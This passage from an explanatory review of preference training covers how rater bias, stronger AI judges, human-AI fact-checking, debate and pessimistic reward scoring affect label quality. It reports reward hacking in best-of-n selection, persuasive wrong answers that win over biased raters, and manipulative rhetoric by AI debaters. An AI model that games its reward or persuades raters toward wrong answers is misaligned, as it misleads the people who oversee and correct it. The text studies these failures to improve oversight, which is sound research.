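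Among those prompts, the method picks the pairs with the widest gap between the scores that DPO implies, which are the pairs where the model is most confident about the judge's choice. Infomax would select such a pair only if several reward models disagreed strongly about the gap, and this method uses only one model. It is closer to the reversed Thompson sampling of Melikidze and colleagues, which pairs a strong answer with a weak one.

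The choice of pairs could also explain some of the results. In DPO, the strength of an update is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave the judge's choice. A label that confirms a 95% forecast therefore has a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a label on an evenly matched pair. If most labels confirm what the model already expects, the model will change less, which would limit both the damage from a bad judge and the benefit from a good one. This can't be the whole explanation, since models trained with active selection still reached win rates of about 97% under DeBERTa.

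The study is evidence that a more elaborate selection method doesn't necessarily make a bad judge more harmful. To test the claim about exploration, researchers would have to repeat the study with infomax or an optimistic bonus, and with a judge whose mistakes resemble people's.

### Queries that allow for a person's mistakes

A system can account for expected mistakes when it chooses which question to ask. The information-gain rule from Bıyık and colleagues does this by taking the system's uncertainty about what the person will choose and subtracting the person's own uncertainty.

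When half the reward models forecast a 90% chance that answer A will win and half forecast 10%, one label is worth 0.53 bits, as in the earlier example. Now suppose the system's estimate is that the rater will pick the wrong answer by random mistake on this pair 20% of the time. The two forecasts become 74% and 26%, because some labels will go against the rater's actual preference. The average forecast is still 50%, so the first term remains at 1 bit, but the person's uncertainty rises to 0.83 bits. The gain drops to 0.17 bits, about a third of what it was.

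The rule may then select an easier pair on which the reward models disagree less. If the models forecast 80% and 20% for another pair, and the rater makes mistakes on it only 5% of the time, the gain is 0.22 bits. A system that ignored rater mistakes would have chosen the harder pair.

In simulations with artificial users, Bıyık and colleagues found that the information-gain rule led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal and slightly fewer than random questions. The improvement was greatest in the early questions, which helped the robot learn faster. The rule can also subtract a penalty for each query, such as the time a person needs to answer it, and stop when no remaining query's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. But if a developer based the penalty on checking time, the rule would avoid the longest answers and leave any errors in them uncorrected.

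These calculations depend on an accurate model of the rater, and a bias that the model leaves out can make the same label misleading. In the worked example, suppose the system considers only two possibilities, that the plain answer is better by 1 or that the persuasive answer is better by 1. If the system assumes an unbiased rater, it predicts that the persuasive answer will win 27% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, and it calculates that a label will provide 0.16 bits of information on average.

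The plain answer is better, but the rater has a bias of 1.5 toward the persuasive answer, which therefore wins 62% of the time. Each win multiplies the system's odds that the persuasive answer is better by about 2.7, and each loss divides them by the same amount. After 20 labels split in that proportion, the odds are about 130 to 1. By its own measure, the system has learned a lot, because almost none of its uncertainty remains.

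If the system accounted for the bias, it would predict that the persuasive answer wins 62% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second. The value of a label would fall to 0.10 bits, but the labels would lead to the right conclusion, since 62% is the rate it would predict in the first case. The bias is therefore harmful because the system doesn't account for it.

Letting raters decline to choose has a similar limitation. Bıyık and colleagues gave their simulated users an "About Equal" option, which consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. At the setting they used, a user who values both options equally picks "About Equal" 46% of the time. The biased rater sees the persuasive answer as better by 0.5, and under the same formula would call the pair about equal 44% of the time. Among the remaining choices, the share favoring the persuasive but wrong answer would rise from 62%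 to 67%.

Developers who know which feature misleads people can also hide it. In *A drop-out mechanism for active learning based on one-attribute heuristics*, Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2025) estimate which attributes of an item are most likely to mislead a labeler who relies on just one, and remove two of them before asking for a label. A doctor might see a patient's record without the measurements most likely to suggest a wrong diagnosis, while the classifier would still train on the complete record. With simulated labelers on ten datasets, this improved the effectiveness of active learning by at least 70%. Researchers could do the same with preference data by removing headings and bullet points from both answers before raters compare them, although length would be harder to hide without changing the content.

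## Sending uncertain responses to a stronger judge, or avoiding them

A developer can hide a misleading feature only after identifying it. A developer who just suspects that raters misjudge uncertain answers can keep exploring but have a better judge compare those answers, or can use pessimism, which trains the model to avoid them. In the worked example, a better judge might notice that the persuasive answer is wrong, while pessimism would steer the model away from that answer before anyone judged it.

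### A second opinion where the reward model is unsure

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, pair a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. Their reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 6,766 preference pairs, reads both answers together, predicts the gap between their scores and computes an uncertainty:

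u = √(1 + λ × φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers representing the pair, Σ is small in directions that the training pairs covered well, and λ sets the scale. The value of u is close to 1 for a familiar pair and rises with distance from the labeled data. A near tie between two familiar answers therefore counts as certain. This is sensible because a second opinion can't remove irreducible noise.

If u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the answers. Otherwise the reward model's prediction stands. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two benchmarks. For comparison, it also gives the percentage when the same number of pairs is sent to DeepSeek-R1 at random.

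| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, most uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, most uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 9–11% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24–27% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 42–44% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Judging the most uncertain 24% of RewardBench took 540 seconds, compared with 361 seconds for a random 24%. Xu, Lu and colleagues infer that uncertain pairs are harder to judge. Even so, selecting pairs by uncertainty reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

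The effect on a trained language model was smaller. When 18% of comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, rose from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending about as many comparisons chosen at random gave 28.5%. Sending a random 6% gave 26.5%, which is worse than sending none, so chance may account for much of these differences.

This experiment improves the judgment without adding exploration. The language model sampled its answers passively, and DeepSeek-R1's verdicts updated the language model but never the reward model. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on those verdicts as a next step. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, which would again raise the worry that human raters get the outputs they judge worst.

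A mistaken verdict can badly distort training under this method, because training treats DeepSeek-R1's preference as nearly certain. If "nearly certain" means 99%, for illustration, the verdict counts as a score gap of 4.6. If DeepSeek-R1 wrongly prefers the persuasive answer, training would treat that answer as better by 4.6 when it is worse by 1. The rater with a bias of 1.5 made that answer look better by only 0.5.

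Timing also matters, because the persuasive answer is a natural candidate for a second opinion only while its score is uncertain. After 100 labels from the biased rater, the reward model may well rank the pair itself, and wrongly, instead of sending it to the better judge. The better judge therefore has to see the answer before then.

### Dividing the labels between a model and an oracle

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model label the easy cases itself. The model answers each problem eight times. An answer with the most common result is labeled as preferred and one with the least common result as rejected. If enough of the eight answers agree (about half worked best), the model's label can be kept. An "oracle" checks 300 pairs per round.

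Some of those 300 are the pairs with the least agreement. Others are pairs on which the model's judgments are consistent, but the problem is unlike those where the oracle has already confirmed its labels. These are included to catch confident mistakes. In the final round with a Llama 3 model, the oracle found 83–87% of the labels chosen this way to be wrong, compared with 70–74% of those chosen as the least consistent in the same confident group. So, at least where verified answers exist, choosing pairs far from them can find errors that checking agreement misses.

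After four rounds, the Llama model's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 34.6% when the oracle's pairs were chosen at random. On the harder MATH benchmark, CoAct trailed every other method in the first round. The model began at 4.6% accuracy there, and agreement among eight answers is a poor guide when nearly all of them are wrong.

Xu, Parmar and colleagues also prove that adding AI labels helps if they are wrong at random and less than half the time. With 300 correct oracle labels and 1,200 AI labels of which 20% are wrong, their formula gives:

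√(1 + 1,200 × (1 − 2 × 0.2)² / 300) ≈ 1.56

Training on the oracle's labels alone would leave the model at least 1.56 times as far from the best policy. The proof covers random label error but not bias, such as a misconception that the model repeats in eight out of eight answers.

In CoAct's main experiments, the oracle was GPT-5 with access to the reference answers, although the paper presents the method as a collaboration between people and AI. Removing the reference answers made little difference, and the researchers conclude that powerful models can replace human labelers. Their tasks all had objective answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about answers that GPT-5 couldn't check.

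### Helping people check hard claims

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), real raters checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses for factual accuracy. An AI fact-checker with web search also judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of verdicts that agreed as its confidence. Measured against high-quality labels, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of raters was right 80.6% of the time.

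On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less, raters were instead more accurate than the fact-checker (71.3% vs. 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

By the same figures, raters were wrong on 28.7% of the sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence and, by subtraction, on about 18% of the others. This is some of the most direct human evidence for the second step of the claim, that people misjudge uncertain cases more often. However, the fact-checker's confidence is not a reward model's epistemic uncertainty, and the figures don't show whether the raters erred more often in one direction.

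Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. Individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but significantly worse when it was wrong. Showing raters two AI write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts made no clear difference.

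In a further round, a majority vote of raters who had evidence was right on 84.5% of these sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Earlier participants could take part again, so practice may explain some of the gain. Once raters had more experience, evidence no longer detectably helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same danger across eight datasets with 416 raters. Without help, groups of three raters were right on 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When raters chose among three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, they were right on only 20.6% of those items. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better where the model was right. The comparison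 is observational, but the pattern is worrying for preference training because a developer looking only at overall accuracy would miss that the labels now repeated more of the model's mistakes.

Debate did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading two AI debaters argue opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser produced no gain. If those averages held for each question, collecting more labels would have reinforced errors before the debate and corrected them after it. In practice, more labels would still reinforce errors on some questions.

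Debaters can also exploit raters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in detective puzzles with known culprits, manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 points toward the side that used it.

### Whether the stronger judge has the same biases

A stronger judge helps with a persuasive answer only if its own bias is smaller than the true gap. AI judges don't seem to be less biased than people about length. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 17.3% in AI judges and 12.9% in people. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided. Some of those longer summaries may have been better, as may some of the longer answers that people choose.

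AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made that error itself, which inflates the apparent accuracy of weaker models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier judges they evaluated.

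However, DeepSeek-R1 evidently resists some stylistic tricks that mislead a reward model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a judge from small differences in content, it ranked 78.9% of pairs correctly. The reward model of Xu, Lu and colleagues ranked 44.9% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated with an AI model's at about 0.41, while two AI models' errors correlated at 0.60. A person and an AI are therefore more likely to catch each other's mistakes than two AIs are, provided the person answers without seeing the AI's verdict.

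### How pessimism lowers a score

Pessimism doesn't require a better judge. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to subtract from an uncertain score. They treat an answer's reward as a distribution p and imagine an adversary who can swap it for a worse distribution Q, at a price that grows with the distance between them:

effective reward = lowest possible value of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)]

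The adversary's best move is to multiply the probability of each possible reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts weight toward low rewards. Substituting this back gives:

effective reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β) under p)

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average inside the logarithm is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes:

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

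Doubling the uncertainty quadruples the penalty. Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty, although they note that the two coefficients could differ. A parallel derivation without the adversary gives μ + σ²/(2β), so optimism adds exactly the amount that the penalty subtracts.

The next table shows the results of both formulas at β = 0.2. The last row adds an invented answer that is better than the plain one but that raters have hardly seen.

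| Answer | Score | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Persuasive, before labels | 0.5 ± 0.8 | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Persuasive, after 100 biased labels | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Good but unfamiliar | 0.9 ± 0.8 | −0.7 | 2.5 |

Before labeling, pessimism clearly rejects the persuasive answer, but the 100 biased labels again reverse the choice. A smaller β delays the change. With β at 0.02, the plain answer still leads 0.55 to 0.2 after 100 labels, and the persuasive answer overtakes it after roughly 200.

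With real ensembles, the normal approximation can make the penalty too large. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives about −0.8, but the approximation gives about −3, which is lower than any of the ten scores. If all ten models score the answer at 1, the penalty is zero no matter how wrong that score is.

### Curiosity turned into caution

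In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested pessimism with a signal usually used for exploration. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers. A curiosity bonus would add this error to the reward model's score, but they subtracted it.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters generated up to 512 answers to each grade-school math problem, and the system returned the one with the highest score. When the score came from the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers, a clear case of reward hacking. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% with 512 answers.

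In one problem, the correct difference between two people's laundry is 100 pounds. Of 1,000 answers, the reward model scored highest a long, step-by-step derivation that arrived at 50. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. The worry is about answers close to this one, and the same error signal used as a curiosity bonus would have raised its score. But Yu and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, and the answer also ignored the required format, which may be why it looked unusual.

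On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult problems from other domains, the answers the reward model picked from 512 candidates were right only 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer raised it to 22.1%.

The earlier paper *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) showed that pessimistic scoring can avoid reward hacking even with noisy labels. The researchers flipped 25% of the training labels at random and used five reward models to select the best of up to 12,500 answers. Averaging the models' scores still led to reward hacking, but taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement avoided it. Because the flips were random, the models had no common bias to learn.

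### Errors that raters have already approved

Pessimism's penalty for uncertainty protects against answers that nobody has labeled, but not against those that raters have wrongly approved many times. It can limit the extra harm from exploration by slowing the discovery of misjudged answers, but it cannot undo labels already in the data. If passive sampling eventually shows raters enough persuasive answers, their labels will remove the penalty.

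The table's last row shows the drawback of pessimism. The good unfamiliar answer scores −0.7 and loses to the plain one, so a pessimistic system would seldom produce it and raters would seldom get the chance to correct its score. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier pessimistic method for keeping all selected answers close to the model's usual output and so missing better ones that were slightly unusual. The math experiment with GEB suggests that this loss can be serious, since the answers that the reference model rarely gave there included the correct ones.

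### Checking the labels before collecting more

Which approach to use seems to depend on whether the developer can check the labels. This is an inference from separate cases, since none of these experiments compared exploration, better judgment and pessimism on the same misjudged answers.

Exploring makes sense where a program can verify a solution or run tests on code, because a wrong answer stops looking promising once it is labeled. Where nobody can check the labels, the developer should improve how answers are judged before collecting more labels. The results from Jain and colleagues support giving raters evidence without a verdict, and asking for their judgment before they see an AI's. Pessimism can hold back unlabeled answers in the meantime, but raters would have to recheck the doubtful labels already collected.

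A small audit can show which situation applies. If raters compare 100 independent pairs with known answers and choose correctly on only 38, their accuracy is more than two standard errors below chance, and more labels of that kind would probably strengthen the error. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar set of trusted examples for finding mistakes that AI judges share. Choosing the pairs is difficult because known answers are most plentiful for questions that are easy to check. A useful audit would include answers that took an expert hours to verify, but give raters only their usual few minutes.
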